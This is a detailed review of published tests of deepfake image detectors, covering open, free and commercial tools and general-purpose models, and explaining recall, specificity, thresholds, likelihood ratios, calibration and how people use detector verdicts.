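*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an older collection of images that someone had already found suspicious. People had either submitted them to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service used mainly by journalists, or flagged them on X as possibly manipulated. The collection includes only pictures with realistic faces, of which 1,208 are fake and 767 are real. The images and the versions of the commercial tools all date from 2024, so the results don't cover recent generators or later updates to the tools.

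The researchers tested three open detectors without retraining them. AUC ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 on the data from the detectors' original publications, but only from 0.52 to 0.56 on the new images, an average relative fall of 45%.

| Open detector | AUC, original data | AUC, 2024 images | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD (frozen CLIP features) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99.9% | 99% |
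| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 87% | 83% |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 29% | 22% |

Only NPR mostly missed fakes. The other two detectors flagged most of the images, both real and fake. One of these, Ojha and colleagues' UFD, had accepted 73% of real images in AIGIBench. Compression probably didn't cause this change, because in AIGIBench it made UFD accept more images as real. A detector's usual direction of error can therefore reverse on a new collection.

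The commercial tools performed much better. Chandra and colleagues tried eight image models on part of the collection, then ran the best three on all of it. Their contracts prevented them from naming the products.

| Commercial tool | Recall | Precision | AUC | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79% | 97% | 0.88 | about 4% |
| Second | 71% | 99% | 0.90 | about 1% |
| Third | 64% | 98% | 0.89 | about 2% |

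These tools also missed between 21% and 36% of the fakes while flagging few real images. When any of them flagged an image, it was nearly always right, at least in this collection, where 61% of the images were fake. The first tool had the highest accuracy, at 86%. The second had the highest AUC and is the source of the 82% quoted earlier for the best commercial detector. Choosing the finalists on part of the same collection probably makes all three look slightly better than they are.

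### Political images

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database. The images date from 2018 to September 2025 and mostly concern US politics. The researchers counted ordinary Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons as fakes too, so some of the misses are not failures to detect AI.

The paper reports a "false acceptance rate", the share of fakes that a tool accepts as real (one minus recall). It never defines the term and sometimes treats it as a measure of false alarms, but the rate must count missed fakes, because a model that labelled every image fake had a rate of 0%.

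The paper also reports 214 fakes and 18 real images, but its percentages fit about 200 fakes and 32 real images. The last column below is calculated from those percentages and shows how few real images the test contained.

| Commercial tool | False acceptance rate | AUC | Real images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 5.5% | 0.96 | 28 of 32 |
| Is It AI | 12.0% | 0.96 | 31 of 31 |
| AI or Not | 12.0% | 0.95 | 31 of 32 |
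| Hive | 18.5% | 0.94 | 31 of 32 |
| Winston | 43.5% | 0.86 | 30 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector | 58.5% | 0.69 | 32 of 32 |

Every detector except Reality Defender accepted nearly all the real images, but these detectors missed between 12% and 59% of the fakes. The test included too few real images to measure specificity reliably. The recall figures deserve more weight because they are based on about 200 fakes, though they may not hold for other material. Hive caught 82% of the fakes here but only 30% in VendorBench-100.

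The best general-purpose models ranked the images about as well as the better commercial tools. GPT-5 missed 18% of the fakes and had an AUC of 0.97, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 14% and had an AUC of 0.93. Other models did much worse, with an AUC of 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 0.54 and 0.74 for six free models. Lin and colleagues suggest that access to online information may have helped the paid models. Such access would help most with well-known political fakes.

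The academic detectors mostly erred towards calling images fake. The most accurate, F3Net, classified 89% of the images correctly and missed only 3% of the fakes. But the percentages imply that it examined 173 fakes and 15 real images with detectable faces, and flagged all 15 of the real ones. Its AUC was 0.72. The test procedure may have contributed to the false alarms, because Lin and colleagues gave each picture the highest score of any face in it, which makes a false alarm more likely in pictures with many faces.

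By contrast, three detectors from a US government research programme, at least two of which were built to detect GAN images, missed more than 80% of the fakes. One, KitwareDetector, missed 172 of the 173 fakes and flagged none of the 15 real images.

### Imitating circulation in the laboratory

Images collected online differ in many ways at once, so it also helps to test fakes with a known history. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who both work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, did this in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. They used two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make more than 500,000 face swaps from three public collections of portraits. Despite the paper's title, these images had not circulated online. The researchers also produced compressed, shrunken and AI-enhanced versions to imitate what happens to such images in use.

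Pirogov and Artemev tested six open face-manipulation detectors, and fewer than half had an AUC above 0.60. The worst had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Compressing or enhancing the images could significantly reduce the detectors' performance. They also point out that the fakes in two datasets widely used to train and test such detectors were mostly made with methods from before 2019.

This experiment covers only two face-swap programs, but its labels don't depend on anyone having exposed a fake. Mislabelled pictures or an unusual choice of cases therefore probably don't fully explain the poor results on circulated images. The AUC figures also show that changing the threshold would not have made the weakest detectors reliable.

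### Fakes that nobody exposed

Every collection of circulated fakes leaves out those that nobody has exposed. If fact-checkers expose one fake in five and a detector catches 60% of those, its recall on all circulating fakes could be anywhere from 12% (if it misses all the unexposed ones) to 92% (if it catches them all). A larger collection of exposed fakes would not narrow that range.

Fakes that have not been exposed may be harder to detect. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a picture to a reliable source, they labelled it fake if it had at least three visible signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. They left out pictures they could not classify, which would include convincing fakes with no known source. Fact-checkers may also consult detectors before publishing, which would make fakes that those detectors miss less likely to enter a collection. Some of the evidence in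 WildAIGC-Bench comes from SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which makes fakes from generators that add it more likely to be included.

Other kinds of selection make the collections harder than typical fakes online. People tended to send TrueMedia.org pictures that they could not judge themselves, and fact-checkers have little reason to investigate an obvious cartoon. Yu and colleagues also removed obviously stylised artwork. The low recall in their test may therefore understate the share of fakes that detectors would catch on a platform that screens every upload. The figure is more relevant to investigators, who also see mainly plausible pictures that matter to someone, but it may still overstate recall on fakes that no one has yet exposed.

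The choice of real images also affects the results. The real pictures in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had aroused someone's suspicion, so they are probably harder to classify than average. In WildAIGC-Bench, 565 of the 638 photographs come from five news sites. PE-518's false-positive rate of 1.7% is therefore mainly an estimate for press photographs, and the rate for phone snapshots or screenshots could be quite different.

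## Tests of the tools that investigators and companies can use

Most investigators and moderators check a picture by uploading it to a free website or paying a company. Two small tests from 2026, mentioned earlier, cover such tools. One compared six free tools with a professional investigator, and the other included five commercial services.

### Free classifiers and forensic platforms

Rettinger and colleagues tested two kinds of free tool. FaceOnLive, Bitmind and DecopyAI are classifiers, which return a verdict and a score. Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify are forensic platforms, which process a picture to bring out possible traces of editing, display the results as maps and leave the verdict to the user. In error level analysis, a common method, the tool saves the picture again as a JPEG and shows how much each region changes. This can reveal a pasted-in region, which often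 has a different compression history from its surroundings.

Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the tests. They put 100 images (63 fake, 37 real) through the forensic platforms and a separate set of 150 images (90 fake, 60 real) through the classifiers. For each platform, an investigator studied all the maps it produced for an image and then decided whether the image was fake. Before running the classifiers, one investigator also judged the 150 images by eye, without knowing which were fake.

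| Tool | Type | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic platform | 83% | 70% | 76% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic platform | 84% | 57% | 70% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic platform | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| FaceOnLive | Classifier | 70% | 92% | 81% |
| Bitmind | Classifier | 52% | 92% | 72% |
| DecopyAI | Classifier | 48% | 93% | 71% |
| Investigator, by eye | – | 94% | 93% | 94% |

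FotoForensics and DecopyAI have almost the same balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. With FotoForensics, the investigators missed 10 of 63 fakes and wrongly flagged 16 of 37 real images. DecopyAI missed 47 of 90 fakes and wrongly flagged 4 of 60 real images. (The paper also gives 83% as the recall for InVID & WeVerify, but only 87% fits its reported accuracy of 69%.)

The contrast is less clear than the table suggests, because the two kinds of tool were tested on different images. Of the 37 real images in the forensic set, 19 had harmless edits such as cropping or brightening. Forensic platforms are designed to reveal editing, so a map could correctly show an edit and still lead to what the study counts as a false alarm. All the false alarms with Forensically (11) and FotoForensics (16) could have come from these edited photographs. InVID & WeVerify led to 23, so at least four were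 on unedited ones. In one case, a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background set off several of InVID & WeVerify's methods at once.

The platforms' recall also depends partly on the investigators, who could see the picture as well as the maps. They flagged 43 of 53 wholly generated images with each of the three platforms. Such different tools would be unlikely to give the same count if the maps alone had decided the verdicts. The study reports no results for the same images without the maps, so the platforms' own contribution is unknown. The breakdown is also doubtful, because it lists 53 generated and 19 tampered pictures, a total of 72, when the set contained only 63 fakes.

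### Blind spots for particular generators

The classifiers' overall recall hides large differences between generators. The table shows how many fakes each one caught.

| Source of the fakes | Images | DecopyAI | FaceOnLive | Bitmind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| StarGAN2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Other GANs | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| SimSwap (face swaps) | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Diffusion models, faces | 20 | 9 | 17 | 14 |
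| Diffusion models, scenes | 20 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| HeyGen (avatars) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FaceOnLive had the highest overall recall but caught only three of the ten fakes from "other GANs", while Bitmind caught eight. A different mix of generators would have changed overall recall. Without the HeyGen images, for example, it would have been 79% for FaceOnLive, 59% for Bitmind and 54% for DecopyAI.

A classifier that detected none of ten HeyGen images may still detect some others. If its true recall is r, the chance that it misses all ten is (1 − r)^10. When r is about 31%, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval. A classifier that catches three in ten HeyGen images could therefore plausibly have produced this result. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, and ten pictures of similar avatars would be weaker evidence than ten unrelated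 ones.

Image size may have contributed too. Of the 90 fakes, 54 measured 500 pixels or less on their longest side, compared with 12 of the 60 real images. FaceOnLive caught 28 of the 54 small fakes and 35 of the 36 larger ones. Since it missed only one larger fake but all ten HeyGen images, at least nine of the HeyGen images must have been small. But it caught more than 60% of the other small fakes, so size alone probably doesn't explain why it missed every HeyGen image.

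Rettinger and colleagues suggest that HeyGen's images lie outside what the classifiers learned in training. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the results without knowing what the classifiers had trained on. BitMind, the company behind Bitmind, has published examples of its image training datasets in *How BitMind's Self-Evolving Detection System Works* (Miyachi, 2026). None is a HeyGen collection, but the list is incomplete.

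The same list raises a doubt about specificity. The real images in the classifier test came from four public datasets, including the face collections FFHQ and CelebA. Miyachi names FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, among the real images that BitMind uses for training and benchmarking. BitMind may therefore have trained on some of the photographs in the test, which would make it more likely to accept them as real. FaceOnLive and DecopyAI could have the same advantage, because many developers use these datasets. All three tools might flag more of an investigator's own photographs than the test suggests. Even without this problem, 55 correct verdicts on 60 real images are compatible with a true specificity from about 82% to 97%.

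### One investigator against three classifiers

The investigator judged 141 of the 150 images correctly, using only zoom, and averaged 43 seconds per image. The classifiers took between 3 and 7 seconds. In the fakes that a classifier had missed, the most common clues were in the eyes and mouth, such as irises of different colours or teeth with no gaps between them.

The investigator was right about all 40 scenes and 101 of the 110 faces. The scenes were probably easier than those in a typical investigation. The real ones were frames from surveillance video and the fakes came from diffusion models, so a picture's style could have shown whether it was real.

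The paper reports agreement and disagreement in percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of images.

| | DecopyAI | FaceOnLive | Bitmind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93 | 112 | 96 |
| Only the investigator right | 48 | 29 | 45 |
| Only the classifier right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In 80% to 89% of the disagreements, the investigator thought the image was fake and the classifier labelled it real. An investigator who catches 94% of the fakes will disagree with a low-recall classifier mainly over the fakes it misses, so this asymmetry is not separate evidence that the classifiers are weak.

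The investigator's verdict was right 94% of the time on its own and 97% of the time when a classifier agreed with it. Agreement added only about three percentage points, though Rettinger and colleagues call it a strong signal.

All of these comparisons depend on one investigator. With 150 images, the 95% interval for that person's accuracy is about 89% to 97%, but it covers only chance variation in the images, not differences between investigators. Many of the fakes came from older generators such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney 6. Images from newer models may have fewer visible flaws in the eyes and teeth, in which case an investigator would do worse on them.

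The March 2026 paper nevertheless concludes that "human evaluators substantially outperform all automated tools" and calls experienced investigators the most reliable single resource. The same team, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), used more cautious wording in a later abstract for DFRWS APAC 2026, a digital forensics conference, and that wording fits the evidence better. The abstract refers to "one blinded investigator" with a "higher accuracy point estimate" than the classifiers, meaning a higher figure in this sample. It describes the error patterns of the two kinds of tool as findings "within their respective datasets" and limits the HeyGen result to the images sampled.

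### The scores on missed fakes

Rettinger and colleagues found little sign that classifiers give the fakes they miss middling scores that could still alert the user. The table shows the average scores for each outcome, converted to a common scale on which 100% means certainly fake.

| Outcome | DecopyAI | FaceOnLive | Bitmind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, flagged | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Fake, missed | 4% | 7% | 24% |
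| Real, accepted | 3% | 4% | 24% |
| Real, flagged | 94% | 76% | 80% |

On average, the fakes that a classifier missed scored almost the same as the real images it accepted. DecopyAI gave the ten HeyGen images an average score of 0.05%, lower than its average for real photographs. Bitmind would have displayed a typical missed fake as "real" with about 76% confidence.

These scores also suggest that sending uncertain images to a reviewer would not help much. Only 17 of DecopyAI's 150 scores and 14 of FaceOnLive's were between 20% and 80%. Bitmind had 97, but 93 of them were between 20% and 40%, the range in which it scored nearly every image it labelled real, correctly or not. A reviewer would have had to recheck almost all of its "real" verdicts.

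The paper also reports that all three classifiers were more confident in their false alarms than in their correct detections. Its figures show this only for DecopyAI, and that average comes from four images.

### Commercial services on 100 difficult images

Providers of paid services can afford more training data and frequent updates, which might help their detectors do better. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five paid services in VendorBench-100, along with seven general-purpose models that accept images and 24 open-source detectors. They converted every system's output to a score between 0 and 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5. The results for the five services were as follows.

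| Service | Fakes caught | Real photographs accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 (99%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 (84%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 (35%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | 0.92 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 (30%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 (25%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | 0.70 |

Neural Defend returned no verdict on one fake. It was the fastest service, averaging 0.18 seconds per response, compared with 22 seconds for Reality Defender.

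Of the 36 systems, 29 had higher specificity than recall. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, caught the same number of fakes as TruthScan and also accepted every real photograph. GLM-5.2, another general-purpose model, caught 90% of the fakes but flagged all 21 real photographs.

Misses were so common partly because Deshmukh and colleagues chose each fake for being difficult in a particular way. The real images were ordinary selfies, portraits and casual scenes, which do little to test specificity. A collection that also included heavily filtered or retouched photographs might have produced more false alarms.

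#### What 21 real photographs can show

The specificity figures are also imprecise. By the same calculation as for the HeyGen images, a service that classifies all 21 photographs as real could have a true specificity as low as about 84%, since 0.84^21 is about 2.5%. Neural Defend classified 18 of the 21 as real, which gives a confidence interval from about 64% to 97%.

These intervals overlap, and the test does not show that Neural Defend raises more false alarms than Hive. The services gave different verdicts on three of the real photographs, and Neural Defend was wrong each time. But if both were equally likely to make such errors, one service would still make all three a quarter of the time. The difference in recall is far too large to be due to chance. Hive's interval runs from roughly 20% to 42%, well below Neural Defend's 99%.

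Larger tests show more clearly how Hive performs. *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated visual misinformation, found that Hive flagged 0.9% of 450 real images and caught 75% of the fakes. Across three tests, including Lin and colleagues' test on political images, Hive correctly classified about 97% or more of the real images and caught between 30% and 82% of the fakes. The share of fakes caught probably varied largely because the tests used different types of fake, though they may also have used different versions of Hive.

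Other tools show a similar imbalance. In *SynCred-Bench*, the commercial service AI or Not caught 54% of the fakes and flagged 7% of the real images. On DFBench, a public leaderboard of image detectors, the commercial detector from Resemble.ai classified 95% of real images and 75% of fakes correctly. The research model RECCE, in second place, classified 99% of real images and 35% of fakes correctly.

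#### Very small images

In VendorBench-100, 78 of the 100 images measured 256 pixels or less on their longest side. Only 21 of the 100 were real photographs, so at least 57 of the 79 fakes were that small. Shrinking a picture removes much of the fine texture that many detectors rely on. Winston AI, a detection company not included in the test, requires images of at least 256 by 256 pixels.

Hive's recall of 30% is therefore mainly an estimate for thumbnails and heavily reduced copies. It may be useful to a moderator who checks profile pictures, but less so to an investigator who has the original file. Deshmukh and colleagues give no results by image size, so the effect of size on each service is unknown. Neural Defend detected nearly all the fakes, so the small images still contained enough evidence for at least one detector.

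#### Whether the generators were new to the services

The misses in VendorBench-100 are weak evidence of a problem with unseen generators. The fakes include images from Sora, Veo, DALL-E, Gemini and HeyGen, and Hive currently lists all of these as sources its detector can identify, though it may have added some of them after the test. Small image size, compression and partial alteration are at least as likely to explain Hive's low recall.

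Results could also depend on which of a service's models is used. Hive runs one model for wholly generated images and another for face swaps. Sightengine says its generated-image detector tests whether an image "was entirely generated by an AI model", and it offers a separate score for face manipulation. Deshmukh and colleagues cite the documentation for the generated-image detector and don't say whether they used the face score. If they didn't, Sightengine's recall of 25% partly reflects face swaps and local edits that this detector isn't designed to catch. A user who reads only one of the two scores could make the same mistake.

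New generators remain a weakness even for services that retrain often. Sightengine warns in *Detect AI-generated images* that its detector may struggle with newly released generators and usually takes a short time to cover them fully. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) measured how much updates improved BitMind's detector, which their company develops. On images from generators that a November version had not been trained on, that version had an AUC of 0.84, while the latest version, from April 2026, had an AUC of 0.90. Rettinger and colleagues published in March, so their figures for BitMind do not cover the April version.

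### Why a vendor might accept more misses

Hive's low recall of 30% in VendorBench-100 did not come from an unusually strict threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues describe 0.5 as the threshold that the systems ship with, but Hive recommends a stricter threshold of 0.9 for both generated images and face swaps. Using 0.9 could not have raised Hive's recall on the same images and might have lowered it.

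The AUC figures indicate how much a lower threshold could help. Hive accepted every real photograph, so each fake it caught must have scored higher than all of them. The caught fakes therefore contribute 0.304 to its AUC of 0.900, and the missed fakes, 69.6% of the total, must account for the rest:

0.900 = 0.304 + 0.696 × q

Here q is the chance that a missed fake scores higher than a random real photograph. It is about 86% for Hive, 88% for TruthScan and 60% for Sightengine. A lower threshold could therefore catch many of the fakes that Hive and TruthScan missed, but it would help Sightengine much less. If Hive's scores for fakes and for real photographs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged three of the 21 photographs, as Neural Defend did, would catch roughly three quarters of the fakes. This is only a rough estimate because there are so few real photographs.

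A vendor can have good reasons not to lower the threshold. Suppose that a score p is the true probability that an image is fake. Flagging the image has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and accepting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper if

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a detector's scores are true probabilities, the best threshold is 0.5 when a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, and 0.9 when a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss. Hive's scores may not be true probabilities. Hive also says only that its recommended thresholds are for "optimized model performance", so there is no direct evidence that it weighed the two errors this way.

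Detection tools are probably cautious about flagging images partly because platforms check so many. A platform that checks a million genuine uploads a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many of the people affected would complain, whereas missed fakes often go unnoticed. A vendor whose customers are mainly platforms would therefore hear more about false alarms than about misses.

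Some vendors' own documents support this explanation, though none directly explains a threshold. Sightengine states in a guide that "false positives are costly", because an analyst who sees an unexplained flag cannot tell whether it is reliable. The company therefore argues for a separate score for each generator. Miyachi and Uys describe performance at low false-positive rates as relevant to content moderation, and their results show how much a strict limit on false positives can reduce recall. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.82 but caught only 24% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%.

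Another possible reason for Hive's high threshold is that its face-swap model judges a picture by its highest-scoring face, which makes false alarms more likely in group photographs. A higher threshold would offset some of that risk, but the model would also miss more swaps in pictures with only one face.

A threshold that suits a large platform may be a poor choice for an investigator with a single disputed picture, for whom a miss could be the more serious error. Hive advises customers to adjust its thresholds to their own use, which requires access to the scores and not only the verdict. TruthScan's *API Documentation* describes a score from 1 to 100, a verdict and a confidence level of high, medium or low, but does not give the score at which the verdict changes. A customer would have to find it by testing images of known origin.

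## What a verdict and a confidence score mean, and how people read them

Recall and specificity measure how often a detector is right about images already known to be fake or real. Someone with a disputed picture needs to know how likely it is to be fake given the verdict, which also depends on how likely it was to be fake before anyone ran the detector.

### From a verdict to a probability

The base rate is the share of fakes among the images that a user checks. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images, 100 of them fake, with DecopyAI, which had a recall of 48% and a specificity of 93% in the test of free tools. At those rates, it would flag 48 of the fakes and 63 of the 900 real images. Only 48 of the 111 flagged images would be fake, which is a positive predictive value, or precision, of 43%.

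The detector labels the other 889 images real, and 837 of them are, so the "real" verdict has a negative predictive value of 94%. That is only four percentage points better than the 90% a newsroom would get by assuming every image was real.

Predictive values change with the base rate, so a figure from one test does not carry over to another user's images. A likelihood ratio leaves the base rate out. It is how many times more probable a verdict is for a fake than for a real image:

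LR("fake") = recall / (1 − specificity) = 0.48 / 0.07 = 6.9

LR("real") = (1 − recall) / specificity = 0.52 / 0.93 = 0.56

To apply the likelihood ratio, a user converts the initial suspicion p into odds, p / (1 − p), and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A suspicion of 50% is odds of 1. A "real" verdict lowers the odds to 0.56, a probability of 36%, and a "fake" verdict raises them to 6.9, a probability of 87%.

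| Suspicion before the check | After "real" | After "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% | 43% |
| 50% | 36% | 87% |
| 90% | 83% | 98% |

An investigator with a single picture can use its source and circumstances, instead of a base rate, to judge how likely it is to be fake before running the detector. Either way, a "fake" verdict from this detector is fairly strong evidence, and a "real" verdict is weak evidence.

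A "real" verdict is even weaker evidence when the detector cannot recognise the generator's images. DecopyAI caught none of the ten HeyGen images in the same test. If its recall is zero, the likelihood ratio of a "real" verdict is 1 / 0.93, or 1.08, which raises a 50% suspicion that an image is fake to 52%. The suspicion rises because the detector flags some real images but none of these fakes. With only ten images tested, the true recall could plausibly be as high as 31%, and a "real" verdict would then lower the suspicion to 43%.

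Users usually don't know which generator to suspect. Suppose a picture has a 50% chance of being real, a 25% chance of coming from a familiar generator and a 25% chance of coming from a new one. The detector catches 90% of fakes from the familiar generator and 6% from the new one, or 48% of fakes overall. A "real" verdict then lowers the chance that the picture came from the familiar generator from 25% to 3%, but raises the chance that it came from the new one from 25% to 32%.

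Earlier test results look different when expressed this way. The last two columns show what happens to an initial suspicion of 50%.

| Detector and test | LR of "fake" | LR of "real" | After "fake" | After "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecopyAI, free-tool test | 6.9 | 0.56 | 87% | 36% |
| Neural Defend, VendorBench-100 | 6.9 | 0.015 | 87% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, circulated images | 38 | 0.41 | 97% | 29% |
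| PE-518, circulated images | 13 | 0.79 | 93% | 44% |
| FakeVLM, circulated images | 1.3 | 0.66 | 57% | 40% |

DecopyAI and Neural Defend provide equally strong evidence that a picture is fake when they flag it, but only Neural Defend's "real" verdict would justify no longer suspecting the picture. Neural Defend's result comes from a small test, and its recall on fakes in circulation could be much lower. FakeVLM has high recall, but both of its verdicts are weak evidence.

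### Why a score of 2% is not a 2% chance

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the images it scores 0.8 are fake. DecopyAI's scores were far from calibrated. It labelled 103 of the 150 test images real and gave those 103 an average score of about 0.035. If the scores had been calibrated, three or four of them would have been fake, but 47 were.

Part of the gap arises because 60% of the test images were fake. If DecopyAI kept the same recall, specificity and scores, its low scores would be about right, on average, for a user with fakes making up 6% of their images. Even a well-calibrated score therefore needs correcting when the share of fakes changes. The user converts the score to odds, multiplies by the odds of a fake in the new mix, and divides by the odds of a fake in the old mix. For example, a calibrated score of 0.8 from an equal mix of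 real and fake images means odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of the user's images are fake, the odds fall to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

No such correction works if the fakes have changed. A score reflects how often similar training images were fake, so it is unreliable for images from a new generator whose fakes resemble the real training images.

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) measured this problem in three detectors trained on face swaps, testing them against a range of generators for 61 combinations in all. Biswas used expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting images into groups by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share of fakes in each group, and averaging the gaps. The error ranged from 0.02 to 0.58. It was higher where detectors were worse at ranking images, and its correlations with AUC, which measures that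 ability, were between −0.95 and −0.98.

That relationship is partly arithmetic, because a detector that keeps returning scores near 0 or 1 for images it cannot rank must have a large calibration error. Biswas tried to correct the scores with a calibrator, a function that replaces each raw score with the frequency observed at that score. He fitted one calibrator on images from six face-swap methods that the main detector handled well, then applied it unchanged to other generators. He also fitted a separate calibrator for each generator, using labelled images from it. The table gives calibration errors for four of the 21 generators.

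| Generator | AUC | Raw scores | Calibrator from familiar generators | Calibrator from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| DDIM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| DiT | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| PixArt | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The calibrator fitted on familiar generators halved the error on BlendFace, one of the methods used to fit it, but barely helped with DiT and PixArt. A vendor that calibrates its scores before release faces the same limit with generators that appear afterwards. About 100 labelled frames from the new generator were enough to fix the problem, but someone with one suspicious picture doesn't have such a sample.

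Low calibration error does not make a detector useful, either. With an AUC of 0.52, the detector could hardly tell DiT's images from real ones. In that case, a good calibrator gives nearly every image a score close to the base rate, which was about 83% in this experiment. Those scores are well calibrated, but a user who already knows the base rate learns nothing from them.

Detectors can be reasonably well calibrated on standard benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.014 for its own detector, DISCERN, on a widely used collection of face-swap videos, and 0.029 for Effort. Letting DISCERN abstain on the least certain 10% of videos raised its AUC from 0.957 to 0.979. But a version of Effort flagged more than half of the real images in REALIS, so a low error on one collection is little evidence of a low error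 on another. Biswas also cites a comparison of 95 detectors by Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, who found that the detectors' confidence was poorly calibrated and only weakly indicated whether a verdict was correct.

A moderator with many images from one source may get a warning that the detector's confidence scores are unreliable for that source. In Biswas's experiments, the average uncertainty of a batch of scores identified the generators with high calibration error almost perfectly, without any labels. That average would not show whether the score for a particular picture is wrong.

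### What the percentage refers to

Detection tools use percentages to mean different things. The web tool Illuminarty estimates the probability that AI generated an image, according to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), whereas Bitmind reports confidence in its own verdict. A picture that one tool marks "2%" could therefore get "real, 98%" from another, and a user who read the second number as the chance of a fake would wrongly conclude that the picture was almost certainly fake.

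The percentage can also cover less than the user wants to know. Sightengine's detector for wholly generated images could reasonably give 2% to a real photograph with a swapped face, because the image is not wholly generated. An image's percentage is also not the tool's accuracy, which has to be measured by testing the tool on many images.

*Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026), a study of systems that run several forensic tools on one image, includes a case that shows how much the format of a score matters. For a face-swapped portrait, one tool returned a score of 0.542 and a second number, 0.169, labelled "llr". The sigmoid of 0.169 is 0.542, so the two numbers carry the same information. If the second is a log-likelihood ratio, as its label suggests, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise a suspicion of 10% to only 12%. The system still recorded a detection because the score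 was above 0.5. Two other tools gave the same picture the highest possible scores, but the system discounted both because their heatmaps marked the whole face instead of a plausible edited area.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held five focus groups with 18 people from the US and EU about labels for AI images. Some participants worried that a detector's probability would be hard to interpret, while one group thought it would help people make up their own minds. The discussions show what participants expected from a percentage, but not whether they would read it correctly.

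### When several tools agree

Running a second detector seems an obvious way to strengthen a weak "real" verdict. Two detectors, each with 48% recall and 93% specificity, would together reduce a suspicion of 50% to 24% if they made their errors independently. If they always gave the same verdict, the suspicion would stay at 36%, however many copies the user ran. The general rule is

LR(both "real") = LR(first "real") × P(second "real" | fake, first "real") / P(second "real" | real image, first "real")

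The last fraction, the second detector's contribution, approaches 1 if that detector misses most of the fakes the first one missed. That is likely when both learned from the same datasets or build on the same pretrained network, as many detectors do with CLIP.

The test on circulated images, in which most systems missed the same 37% of fakes, gives an estimate of the effect. All eight general-purpose models accepted the same 89 of the 600 fakes (15%) as real. They flagged an average of 5.6% of the real photographs, so between 55% and 94% must have passed all eight. A unanimous "real" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio between 0.16 and 0.27. This lowers a 50% suspicion that an image is fake to between 14% and 21%. If the models had missed fakes independently, the same verdict would have lowered it to less than 1%.

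A person who judges images well may add more to one detector than a second detector would. In simulations by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, combining human and machine judgements worked best when the two were similarly accurate and their decisions weren't strongly correlated. When their decisions were nearly identical, no combination could beat both the machine and a majority vote of people. They also cite evidence that people's decisions tend to resemble other people's more than a machine's.

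### What people do with a detector's prediction

In the best-known experiment on this, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh and colleagues showed videos to 15,016 participants across two online studies. Ordinary viewers and the leading detection model were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who could see the model's prediction were more accurate than people or the model alone, but a wrong prediction often made them less accurate.

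Participants first gave a percentage for how confident they were that a video was a deepfake, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their answer, so the researchers could see people change their minds. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which reanalyses the data, reports that the model was about 65% accurate on new videos. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) notes that one part of the work, with 304 paid participants, had no comparison group. Everyone in it saw the model's prediction, so some of the changes could have come from having a second chance to answer.

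*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily people accept advice from AI by reanalysing more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including decisions about deepfake videos, skin cancer diagnoses and news headlines. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

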